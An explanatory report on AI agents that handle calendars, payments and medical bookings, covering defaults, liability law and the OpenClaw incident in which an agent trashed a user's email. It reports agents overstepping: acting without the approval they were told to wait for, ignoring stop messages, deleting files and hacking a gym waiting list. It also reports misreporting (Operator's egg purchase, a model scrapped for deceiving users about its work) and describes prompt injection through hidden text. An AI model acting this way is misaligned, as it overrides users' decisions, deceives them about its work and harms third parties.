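# AI agents that manage schedules, money and healthcare: stakes, accountability and design

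## What changes when software acts instead of advising

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans steps and carries them out through other software, such as email, a browser or a banking app. A chatbot may run on the same model, but it returns text and waits for the next question, while an agent sends messages, books appointments or makes payments. Delegation means giving an agent the authority to act, within limits that a person states or assumes. The user is the person the agent acts for, and the provider is the company that makes or runs it. A deployer is a business that uses an agent, such as a clinic that answers its patients' calls with one.

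Bad advice does harm only if somebody follows it, and the reader has at least a moment to notice that it is bad. By the time the user sees an agent's mistake, the meeting has already been moved or the money spent. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) write in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, that "the user delegates the goal, and the agent chooses what actions to take". The user never thought about many of those actions, and somebody has to bear the loss when one turns out badly.

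### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types, "Move my Thursday so I can see the doctor, and pay the bill." In *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a joint body of four UK regulators, lists three capabilities that an agent brings to such a request: planning, using other software as tools, and remembering earlier dealings. These work together in a loop, in which each action changes what the agent reads next. Italics below mark every choice that the user did not state.

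The agent starts by opening the calendar, searching the inbox and looking up what it has stored from earlier requests. It finds four meetings on Thursday, a check-up reminder from a family doctor, an old letter from a skin specialist, and two unpaid bills, one for electricity and one from the clinic. Before it can do anything else, it has to work out which Thursday, which doctor and which bill the user means.

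Planning means breaking the request into smaller tasks and ordering them. It is safer to look for an appointment before changing the calendar, because an agent that clears the day first and then finds no free slot has disrupted four meetings for nothing. The plan also sets which meetings may move, how far, and how much travel time to allow.

The agent can then telephone the clinic or sign in to its website, though the user never mentioned using the saved password. The booking form has a field for the reason for the visit and a choice between a nurse on Thursday and the doctor a week later.

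Finally, the agent acts. It books the nurse's 10.40 slot and in doing so *agrees to the clinic's cancellation fee*. It writes to everyone in the meetings it has moved, and *whether the message mentions a clinic* determines what colleagues learn about the user's health. It chooses *the account* and *the date* for paying the electricity bill, and pays *the full balance rather than an instalment*.

The user specified two details and the agent decided fifteen others. Most of those decisions will be right or harmless, and a user who had to specify all fifteen would rather do the job alone. *Reckoning with AI Agents*, Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert's account of a 2025 Oxford symposium, reports the panellists' view that much of an agent's usefulness comes from its autonomy, and that rigidly requiring human approval often defeats the purpose. The drawback is that the agent compares options, accepts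 terms, pays and shares data in quick succession, which the DRCF calls the "bundling" of actions. The user never sees these as separate decisions, and so may miss a cancellation fee that would have been on screen if they had booked by hand.

### Three kinds of default

A preset default is a setting the designer chose that applies unless the user changes it. In the Thursday request, one preset may determine which account pays the bill, and another whether the agent pauses before paying. Presets can also decide who has an agent, since an organisation that does nothing gets agents if they are on by default. OpenAI's announcement of 2 December 2026, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, describes dots, the company's personal agents, as "enabled by default" for ChatGPT Enterprise, its plan for large organisations. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports a free trial through 13 January,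 when the default takes effect.

An inferred default is what the agent does when the user's instructions don't specify what to do, such as assuming that "the bill" means the electricity bill. These inferences can go well beyond the user's request. *Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers* (Joshi, 2025) describes a case from early 2025 in which a user asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent, to find a nearby shop with the cheapest eggs. The agent bought a dozen for $31 in total, without approval, and then misreported the cost. OpenAI had assured users that Operator would ask for confirmation, so a preset should have stopped the purchase, but the agent acted on its inference anyway.

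A liability default is the rule that determines who bears a loss when nobody has agreed otherwise. If an agent pays the wrong company, payment, contract or tort law determines whether the user gets the money back and from whom. Parties can agree to a different rule, as some US banks do with terms that make customers liable for their AI agents.

The difference between a preset and an inference matters most after something has gone wrong. A designer chose the preset, wrote it down and could have tested it, so someone can ask the designer to explain it. No person chose the inference, which a model generated at the moment of use and which might have been different the day before. Liability defaults affect how agents use both presets and inferences, because a provider that pays for wrong guesses has more reason to make its agent ask often than one that never pays.

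### Scheduling, money and health compared

The same error rate causes very different damage in a calendar, a bank account and a medical record. The table gives rough orderings, not measurements.

| | Can the user undo it? | Time until someone notices | Size of the loss | Effects on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Usually, if the old slot is still free | Hours or days, at the latest when somebody fails to turn up | Mostly small: time, goodwill, a cancellation fee | Everyone in the meeting, and whoever wanted the slot |
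| Finance | Often for a card payment, through a dispute; seldom for an instant transfer; a sold share costs whatever the market now asks | Days or weeks, until the next statement; longer for small repeated charges | From a few dollars to a person's savings | Payees, joint account holders, dependants |
| Healthcare | Yes for most paperwork; no for a dose already taken | Minutes for some drugs, years for a missed diagnosis | From a second phone call to a death | Carers, other patients in the queue, clinicians who rely on the record |

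The risk of letting an agent manage a calendar depends on what is being scheduled. It is low for coffee with a friend but higher for a medical appointment. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) cites a 2025 survey which found that patients in US metropolitan areas wait 23.5 days on average for a nonurgent physical examination with a family doctor. If an agent cancels such an appointment by mistake, it can recover the slot only if nobody else has taken it. Otherwise, the user may have to wait about three more weeks.

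Some actions can also be reversed only for a limited time. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices only when it is too late for a refund. How soon a user notices a mistake depends heavily on what the agent reports about its own work. A user who cannot rely on those reports has to wait for the bank statement or the missed appointment. The misreported egg bill is a small example of unreliable reporting. OpenAI disclosed a larger one the day before it launched dots, when it said it had scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent,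 at Dev Day*, 2026). The company put dots on a different model, GPT-6 Astra, which it calls much better aligned.

Third parties have the least protection, since they never agreed to deal with an agent. Newsroom America reports that the journalist Casey Newton tested a dot that declined a radio programme's invitation because it clashed with his schedule. Newton may well have wanted it to decline. But if he had preferred to move the other engagement, the producer would have booked another guest, with no way of knowing whether Newton or his software had refused.

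### Why joining the three raises the stakes

A person who uses separate apps for their calendar, bank and clinic carries the information between them and sees each transfer. An agent with access to all three removes that check. Suppose it misreads which Thursday the user meant, moves the wrong week's meetings and books a clinic appointment the user will not attend. The missed appointment delays the user's care, and the clinic charges a fee to the card on file. The fee leaves the account short, so the electricity payment fails and the bill goes unpaid. Each step after the misreading was correct given the information the agent had, so testing the payment step alone would not reveal a fault.

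An agent with access to several sources of personal data can also learn more by combining them than it could from each one separately. Joshi points out that an agent that reads email, calendar and messages to arrange meetings can infer medical conditions and financial activity. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that an agent could infer cognitive decline, financial distress and immigration status from material it gathered for unrelated tasks. For example, by combining weekly appointments at a cancer clinic, a drop in salary and a late electricity bill, an agent could infer that somebody is ill and running out of money, which is information an insurer, a lender or a fraudster would value.

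Prompt injection exploits the same connections. An attacker plants text in material an agent reads, and the text makes the agent follow someone other than its user. Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* warns that a website, email or document may carry instructions hidden from the user but visible to the agent, and that these could lead it to place an order without confirmation or change a delivery address. An agent that can only read the inbox might leak what is in it. If the agent also has the bank login, hidden text in a forged electricity bill could get it to send the user's money to the attacker.

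Broad access also has benefits. An agent that sees both the calendar and the account can notice that a bill is due two days before payday, or that a drug refill will run out during a holiday. Genasci Smith and colleagues, who want tighter rules, accept that broad access makes agents useful. The same permission also creates the exposure, so a designer who restricts it reduces both the benefit and the risk.

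### How far agents act alone in late 2026

The DRCF arranges AI services on five levels of autonomy. The right-hand column applies each level to the Thursday request.

| Level | What the system does | The Thursday request |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Only what the user asks in the moment, with no memory and no outside action | Summarises Thursday's meetings |
| Assistant | Plans a few steps and uses approved tools, but leaves execution to the user | Suggests a slot and drafts the messages |
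| Operator | Carries a bounded task from start to finish once the user authorises it | Books, moves, pays and reports back |
| Collaborator | Starts and coordinates work without constant prompts, and seeks approval for high-impact decisions | Notices that a check-up is overdue and finds a slot unasked |
| Autonomous actor | Makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help, perhaps under a budget limit and an off switch | Runs calendar, bills and care with no request at all |

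In March 2026 the DRCF placed most working systems at the assistant or operator level and described the top two levels as still largely theoretical. Companies have since advertised consumer products that come close to its description of the fourth level, the collaborator. OpenAI advertises dots as assistants that "find ways to help before you ask". A dot may notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal, or spot that a television the user bought weeks ago now costs $300 less and start a refund request once the user approves.

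OpenAI is more cautious with payments. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a digital wallet, released on 13 November, that lets an agent pay without access to the card details and requires a security check for every purchase. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) explains that the user reviews the items and the total, picks the card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. It adds that OpenAI intends to give the agents more control over time. Since one product has different levels of autonomy for different actions, it makes more sense to ask how autonomous an agent is when it pays than how autonomous it is overall.

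In December OpenAI extended dots from Pro subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide, and the wallet to Plus users in the United States. Ortiz reports that dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager, and that a new activity view lets users monitor, stop or redirect background work.

Google released its rival free of charge. Users of the Gemini app move from advice to action by switching from "Chat" to "Task". Technopolis News' *Google widens Gemini Tasks access on its new Hydrogen model* (2026) traces the feature from a small test in May to a release for hundreds of millions of people in November. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) describes how Gemini phoned two car dealerships at once for Josh Woodward, the Google vice president in charge, waited on hold, booked a service and put it in his calendar, all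 in under five minutes. It can also buy things within a spending cap, and it is designed to pause before critical steps such as clicking "Buy". Despite the headline, the article gives examples of Gemini analysing an electricity bill and shopping, but none of it paying a bill.

An AI agent can book a doctor's appointment only if the provider or booking service gives it access. Zocdoc, a US booking service, has opened its scheduling network to autonomous agents (Yesil, 2026, *Zocdoc Opens Scheduling Access to Autonomous AI Agents*). Hospitals have not yet decided whether to let them in. *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling* (Bruce, 2026) quotes Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer at Emory Healthcare, who thinks health systems must either block patients' agents or build their own. Kayser reports that Amazon already sells clinics an agent that answers the phone, books visits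 and takes refill requests. A patient's agent may therefore deal directly with the clinic's, with no person on the line to notice an odd date.

Agents can attempt more tasks than they can complete reliably. ShellBench, a test built from more than ten million anonymised real interactions, put models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta through everyday agent tasks in November 2026, and the most advanced failed more than a third of the time, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI把主动型个人助理Dots推向ChatGPT Plus用户，可盯账单降价并在授权后付款* (2026), a Chinese news report. Such a figure is less surprising for long tasks, which give small errors many chances to occur. If a task has twelve steps and each independently succeeds 97% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 69% of the time (0.97¹²). This is only a rough illustration, because real steps are not independent and good agents catch some of their own mistakes.

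### Who answers for the harm

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for another, the principal, with the principal's consent and under the principal's control. The agent's acts bind the principal when the agent has actual or apparent authority. Actual authority covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on the principal's words or actions. Apparent authority covers what an outsider reasonably believes the agent may do, based on what the principal has led the outsider to think. Suppose an employer tells an office assistant to spend no more than $500 but never mentions the limit to the regular supplier, and the assistant orders goods for $800. The assistant had apparent but not actual authority for the order, so the employer must probably pay the supplier and can then claim against the assistant for breaking the instruction.

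That last step fails with software. An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. Genasci Smith and colleagues explain that the law treats software as an instrument of the person using it, and that an AI agent has neither legal personality nor assets to pay a judgment. They also note that an agent today usually presents the user's own credentials, so it looks like the user to a bank or hospital, which cannot refuse a request that goes beyond what the user delegated. The clinic's claim for its cancellation fee is therefore still valid, while the user can seek compensation only from the provider. The provider does not automatically owe the user the duty of loyalty that requires an investment adviser to put the client first.

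Whether a claim against the provider succeeds depends largely on which of two standards applies. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The injured person must show that the other party owed a duty of care, broke it, and so caused the damage. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test for a breach as an inequality. A party is at fault for leaving out a precaution when

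B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Take a confirmation step, a pause in which the agent shows what it is about to do and waits for approval, and some invented numbers. If it costs the user ten seconds, and an hour of the user's time is worth $30, then B is about 8 cents. If one payment in 200 would otherwise go to the wrong company and cost $300, P × L is $1.50, and leaving out the step looks careless. For calendar changes with the same error rate and a typical loss of $5, P × L is 2.5 cents, and the step is not worth its cost. A single rule on when to ask, applied to every domain, will be wrong in some of them.

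Strict liability makes a party pay without proof of carelessness. Its most familiar form covers defective products, though the injured person must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. In the United States, it mainly covers bodily injury and property damage, and courts generally leave purely financial loss to contract law. It could therefore cover a harmful dose but would not cover a misdirected payment. It is also unsettled when software counts as a product.

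Some philosophers hold that learning machines create harms for which nobody is rightly to blame. Andreas Matthias named this idea in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that people are responsible for a machine because they can know and control what it will do. A machine that learns from experience behaves in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict, even in principle, so neither can rightly be held responsible. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap in responsibility. A default that an agent infers fits this description well, since no engineer chose how to interpret "the bill".

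The main objection is that people who could foresee the kind of harm are still responsible even if they could not predict the details. The owner of a dangerous dog is responsible for letting it run loose, even without knowing whom it will bite. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that the ways people hold one another responsible are flexible enough to cover learning machines as well. On this view, the problem is that too many parties could be held responsible. Shavit and colleagues illustrate this with their plane ticket example, in which the model's developer could have made the model more reliable, the company running the product could have required approval, the user could have withheld the power to buy, and the airline could have insisted on a human buyer, so each can blame the others.

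Defenders of the gap can reply that harm may occur even when everyone in the chain has taken reasonable care. The same is true of ordinary accidents, and strict liability can assign the cost of those without finding anyone to blame. For consumer agents, the objection to the gap seems stronger. Newsroom America quotes Woodward as saying that Google had tested Gemini's tasks extensively but had not eliminated all mistakes. A company that releases a product knowing this has foreseen the kind of harm it may cause, even if it has not foreseen the specific case.

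Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who wrote *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator protects the technical system by taking the blame for a failure, even if that person had little control over the system. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left a confused crew in control of an aircraft they had barely been flying by hand.

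A confirmation step can put a user in the same position. The fingerprint proves that the user approved the payment, even if approval fatigue, the decline in attention as such requests multiply, had set in by the thirtieth request of the day. The user can catch a wrong bill or a wrong account if the screen shows "Pay $212 to the electricity company, full balance, from the joint account?" If it shows only "Pay $212?", the fingerprint records consent to choices that the user never saw.

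## An email agent that deleted messages it was told to leave

In February 2026 an AI agent began clearing out Summer Yue's inbox, although she had told it to wait for her approval. Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where she works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that users instruct through a chat app. According to Fortune (2026), its website opens with "Clears your inbox, sends emails, manages your calendar, checks you in for flights."

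### What Yue asked for and what happened

Yue ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini and messaged it over WhatsApp. It had worked well for weeks on what she called her toy inbox, a small account of unimportant mail, before she gave it her real one. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, she asked it to check that inbox "and suggest what you would archive or delete", and added "don't action until I tell you to".

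Yue's screenshots show that at 6.00 p.m. she asked the agent to describe what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". Meanwhile the agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its list of messages to keep. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there, as Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports.

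How much email Yue lost is less clear than the headlines suggest. Landymore, in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, quotes a later message in which the agent wrote that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete email. Archived messages leave the inbox but stay in the account, and Gmail, the service named in the agent's commands, normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days. Yue could probably have restored most of the email, but she would have had to sort through hundreds of messages.

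### How the instruction disappeared

An AI model has no memory of a conversation beyond the text it receives each time it runs. That text has a maximum length, the context window, measured in tokens of roughly three-quarters of an English word each. The window has to hold the user's instructions and everything the agent has read, so each email it opens takes up room. When the window is nearly full, OpenClaw "compacts" the conversation. It replaces the older messages with a model-written summary and keeps only the most recent ones word for word. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares the result to a JPEG image, which saves space by discarding detail.

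By the time the agent had read much of a large inbox, Yue's instruction was one of the older messages, and she says compaction dropped it. The agent still had the task of clearing out old mail, but no longer had the seven words that required her approval first.

Some invented numbers show why weeks of success with a toy inbox had told Yue so little. Suppose the context window holds 200,000 tokens and the average email takes up 500. Under the rule in *Compaction*, a page of OpenClaw's current documentation, compaction would start at 75% of that window, which is 150,000 tokens or 300 emails. A toy inbox of 50 emails takes up only 25,000 tokens, so Yue could have repeated the trial every day in a fresh conversation without ever triggering compaction, the step that failed. The trial showed that the model would follow an instruction in its context, but the size of the real inbox triggered compaction,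 which removed the instruction.

Compaction is Yue's own diagnosis, and two details leave some room for doubt. She had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in OpenClaw's configuration files, but Windows Central quotes her as saying that she might have missed something. The agent also answered "Yes, I remember" when she asked about her instruction. That answer is poor evidence, because her question put the instruction back in the context window, and a model generates an account of its past actions in the same way as any other text. Compaction better explains why the agent followed the instruction for weeks and then failed to on the first large inbox. But even if the model still had the instruction and disregarded it, the design was unsafe, because no other part of the system enforced it.

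### Three designs for the same task

Yue's agent only needed to read her mail to make the suggestions she wanted, but it could also trash messages. Gmail lets a user give a program narrower access, such as permission to read messages but not change them. If a program with read-only access tries to trash a message, Google's servers reject the request, even if the model has lost the user's instructions. Another design lets the agent delete messages only by moving them to a folder from which the user can restore them.

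| Design | Does it prevent the mass deletion? | Can the user get the mail back? | What harm remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Only while the model has the instruction and follows it | It makes no difference | All of it |
| Permission without delete rights | Yes | There is nothing to restore | The agent can still read everything, and may leak it if it can also send |
| Deletion to a recoverable folder | No | Yes, until the folder empties | Hours of sorting, and any message the user needed in the meantime |

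An agent without delete rights can still save the user from deleting every message by hand. It can produce a list, the user can tick the messages to remove, and a separate program can delete exactly those. That program contains no language model, so it has no instructions that could be lost. The user still has to read the list, and experiments are needed to show how carefully people read such requests.

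Yue had roughly this kind of recoverable folder, more by luck than by design. It works only if the agent cannot also empty it, and many tasks have no such folder. In Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the agent also deleted a year of lecture notes. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season from it, which now cannot air. A recoverable folder doesn't help with sent mail either, because the sender can't control a message once it reaches someone else's inbox. Egbon (2026), in *Claude can help manage your email inbox*, advises against letting Anthropic's model send email without the user's approval.

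Commenters on Yue's posts suggested other remedies, including a larger context window and a second OpenClaw to watch the first. A larger window would only postpone compaction. A second agent might catch some mistakes, but it would also be a model following written instructions, and it would be of little use unless it could block the first one's commands.

### Stop commands and what OpenClaw changed

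OpenClaw already had a stop command. Readers told Yue that the program recognises a plain "stop", according to Tom's Hardware. With a command of this kind, the software around the model matches the word and halts the run, so the model never interprets it. None of Yue's three messages consisted of that word alone, so OpenClaw presumably passed them to the model as ordinary text.

OpenClaw's version 2026.2.24, released within days, added "stop openclaw", "please stop", "do not do that" and equivalents in other languages as stop phrases. It also ignores trailing punctuation, as in the release notes' example, "STOP OPENCLAW!!!". Two of Yue's three messages would now work, the earlier of them sent at 6.01. "Stop don't do anything" is not among the listed phrases, and the phrase must still be the whole message. This strictness is reasonable, because a user who writes "stop sending me the weekly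 summary" does not want to halt everything. But somebody watching their mail disappear is unlikely to remember which phrases work, and with a large red stop button they would not need to.

The same release notes refer to a control that could have helped more. OpenClaw can hold any command that is not on an approved list until the user allows it, and this check also runs outside the model. The release fixed a flaw that could have let the approval message show only part of the command, so a user might have approved more than they could see. Such lists can also be too coarse. The same program probably both searched Yue's mail and trashed it, so a user who had approved the whole program for searching would have approved the deletions too.

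New installations of OpenClaw now handle compaction more carefully. They check each summary for missing requests, carry a copy of the user's current request through repeated compactions, and remind the agent beforehand to save important notes to a file. If a summary keeps failing the checks, OpenClaw stores the best one it has and warns the user that older details and pending requests may be gone, a fallback the documentation calls "deliberately lossy". If the summary times out, OpenClaw can remove older messages without any notice in the chat. An instruction is therefore more likely to survive than in most long chats, but it can still be lost.

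Yue's agent responded by writing a rule into its memory file that it must show its plan and get explicit approval before acting. LatestLY reports that the rule covered calendars as well as email. Text in that file survives compaction, so a rule there is safer than one in the chat. But the model can still fail to follow the rule, and an agent that can add rules to the file can usually change them too.

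At least one later change widened what agents can do rather than narrowing it. The notes for a later OpenClaw release include a warning that agents with the right tools can now read one another's conversations, including those of other users, if several agents share one server and the owner has left the relevant settings blank. Because this is the default, an owner who upgrades without reading the notes may give agents wider access unknowingly.

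### A cancelled specialist appointment

Calendar changes are harder to undo, because a calendar entry is often only a record of an arrangement with somebody else. In an invented example, Ana has epilepsy and has waited ten weeks to see a neurologist at 10 a.m. next Tuesday. On Friday her manager calls a budget meeting for the same hour, and her email assistant accepts it. Koskela (2026), in *How to get Copilot to stop automatically accepting your manager's meetings?*, describes such a problem with Microsoft's assistant in Outlook, though he did not know whether anyone else had experienced it. Ana then asks her agent to sort out next week's clashes.

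The agent finds eight people in the budget meeting and only Ana in the appointment. It infers that the appointment is easier to move, cancels it on the clinic's website and books the next free slot, which is ten weeks away. Within an hour, the clinic offers the old slot to the first patient on its waiting list, who takes it.

Ana notices on Monday evening. She can restore the calendar entry with one click, but the appointment no longer exists. Her total wait is now 20 weeks instead of ten, and if the neurologist was going to adjust her medication, she'll spend the extra ten weeks on the old dose. Her brother has taken Tuesday morning off to drive her, and her family doctor is waiting for the specialist's letter before changing another prescription. The patient who got her slot has benefited, and the clinic could undo the mistake only by taking the slot back. The agent counted how many people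 each change would disturb, but didn't consider how much it would disturb them.

The title of the entry causes a separate problem. Ana's calendar has an entry called "Neurology: epilepsy review", but her colleagues can see only that she is busy. If the agent tells her manager that she can come "now that her neurology appointment has moved", it discloses information that her calendar settings hide, and the disclosure can't be undone. Ana could protect her privacy by calling the entry "Appointment", but that would also remove the best clue that the agent should leave it alone.

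An instruction never to cancel medical appointments has the same weakness as Yue's instruction. A permission that lets the agent rearrange Ana's own entries, but not cancel anything with an outside party, would have prevented the whole sequence. A recoverable folder would restore the calendar entry but not the appointment slot. The nearest equivalent for calendars is a delay. If the agent's software notifies the user and holds every cancellation for a day before sending it, Ana keeps the slot during that day and the cancellation can be undone without affecting anyone.

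A delay on the user's side does not protect people whom the agent harms for the user's benefit. In August 2026, TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class* retold a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC about a man named Andrew, who had asked an agent to book him a class. The agent booked it, but also hacked the waiting list to move him up and removed somebody who was ahead of him. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) identifies the agent as OpenClaw, and Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* quotes its apology, "sorry about that". Only the gym's own software could have protected the other customer, by refusing changes to anyone else's booking, and it evidently failed to do so. A limit outside the model cannot be left out of a summary, but it may have flaws that an agent may find.

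### Whether Yue was at fault for granting access

Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success had made her overconfident. The case against her is good. She gave an agent the power to trash her mail when she wanted only its advice, and she moved from a toy account to her real one without an intermediate test. Her safeguard was a line in a chat, which Tom's Hardware considers almost certain to be forgotten eventually. The risk was also known in her industry. Landymore reports that executives at Meta and other companies had banned OpenClaw from work machines. On this view, whoever grants the access should bear the loss. Some US banks reason similarly when they expect customers, under their terms, to revoke an agent's access.

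Fortune's reply that even a director at Meta had difficulty with compaction is weaker than it sounds, because alignment research and running an agent on a home computer are different skills, and people with more practice at running agents spotted her mistake at once. But most users have neither skill, and Yue's instruction was what a sensible person would say to a human assistant, who would not forget it because the inbox was large. Users also can't be relied on to notice failures. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 experienced users, and the failures they rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.

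Learned Hand's test for negligence suggests asking who could have taken the precaution most easily. Suppose 100,000 people connect an agent to their email, and each needs an hour to learn about context windows and set up narrower access, for a total of 100,000 hours. If the developers spent 1,000 hours making read-only access the default, with delete rights as a separate choice, they would provide the same protection in a hundredth of the time. These numbers are invented, but the gap would be large with most other numbers too. Yue was careless, but the default had more effect than her carelessness on how many other people would make the same mistake.

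Yue might still be unable to recover anything from the developers. Joshi notes that most makers of agents disclaim responsibility by supplying them "as-is". A volunteer project that charges nothing can also fairly argue that it owes its users less than a company selling subscriptions does. Yue bore most of the loss herself, and she had chosen to run the experiment. That reasoning does not apply to Ana's brother or to the gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list, since neither had given an agent access to anything.

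## Experiments on what people delegate and when they want to be asked

Summer Yue told her agent to wait for her approval, but it did not. Research from 2026 shows that other people also want a say in anything that matters, yet they approve most of what an agent proposes, including actions they never requested. Asking more often will therefore not always make an agent safer.

### Twenty students and an email to a professor

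In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), Pochampally, An and Chen asked 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech to do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, the program Yue had used. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent. After each task they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven measures. The table gives the averages for three of them.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
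|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students named the missing confirmation step as the riskiest part of the email task, although most thought the email itself adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for cases where the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without asking. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have stopped, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". The agent had stayed within its instructions, which were to draft and send the email.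 But the student wanted to decide again after seeing the finished text, and no instruction given beforehand can replace that decision.

The submission check had the highest stakes of the five tasks, but the students wanted to be asked about it least. Pochampally and colleagues infer that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, not merely when the stakes are high. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. In the submission check, the agent only named a file, which the student could open before anything happened, so students may simply have trusted the agent more to advise than to act. The email task also got the lowest success score, and poorer work may explain part of the drop in trust. Every student did the tasks in the same order. This version of OpenClaw also sent email without showing it to the student first, so the ratings partly reflect how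 that version worked.

The scheduling task drew a milder complaint from eight students, who were surprised that the agent had saved the schedule as a file without telling them. A file is easy to delete, and a line in the agent's report would probably have satisfied them.

### What other users complain of and wish for

Reddit users complain more about agents that fail to ask than about agents that ask too often. Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 posts from eight communities and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent departing from what its user expected. In 276 of these the agent took a consequential step without asking, and in 81 it asked when it should have carried on.

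Counts of Reddit complaints are a poor guide to how common each failure is. When 73 survey participants read scenarios describing failures, the share who had experienced a given failure was unrelated to its share of the Reddit complaints. Unprompted recall was not much better as a guide, since only about half of the users could describe a specific failure, and nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, which 13 of the 16 people who later read about it had experienced.

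The users gave needless questions an average of 1.93 on a five-point scale of seriousness, one of the lowest scores among 23 failures. They gave agents that bypass security controls 4.24. By these ratings, an agent in doubt should ask. But someone who reads one scenario about a needless question does not experience the burden of answering the fortieth. Among users who had lived through a failure, the most common long-term response was to change the agent's instructions, but that safeguard had already failed Yue. People who had only imagined the failure were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions.

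In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each person read nine scenarios from a pool of 45, one for each of nine areas of life, and said how much of the task an AI should do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). The average was 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication, 2.07 for personal finance, 1.95 for physical health and 1.51 for mental health. Respondents wanted to hand over the entire task in 17.0% of finance responses and none of it in 18.7%. Both figures are above the survey's overall rates, and a bank's default setting based on the average preference would suit neither group.

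Respondents who accepted some automation also described how the AI should work. One wanted the AI to find and coordinate times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues call this arrangement "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final decision. They present it as a recurring preference, but only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly asked for review, approval or a veto.

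All three studies suggest that people set limits by the action rather than by the agent. The studies differ on how strongly people want to be asked. Nearly all the students wanted this, but few of Wheeler's respondents mentioned it in their free-text answers. The students had just seen an email being sent, whereas Wheeler's open question did not mention approval. Mittal's results show that people bring up little without a cue, so Wheeler's figure of 8.8% probably underestimates how many people want to be asked. Communication was the area Wheeler's respondents were second most willing to hand over, but email was the task on which the students trusted the agent least. People may like the idea of an AI handling their correspondence but feel differently when a message goes to their professor.

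These samples leave out many of the people whom agents could help most. Nearly half of Mittal's users were software engineers, and at most one in ten of Wheeler's respondents was 55 or older, although older people tend to have more prescriptions and appointments to manage. None of the three studies gave people a long run of requests, so they could not show how people handle one.

### What people do when an agent asks

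The best usage data come from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers Claude Code, a programming agent that at the time asked for approval of each action by default. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that people move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

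That reading is plausible, though some of the rise may come from cautious users giving up before they reach 750 sessions. It also applies better to code than to money, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but intervening after an instant transfer achieves nothing. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the agent actions in a separate sample to be irreversible, and nearly half of that sample was software engineering.

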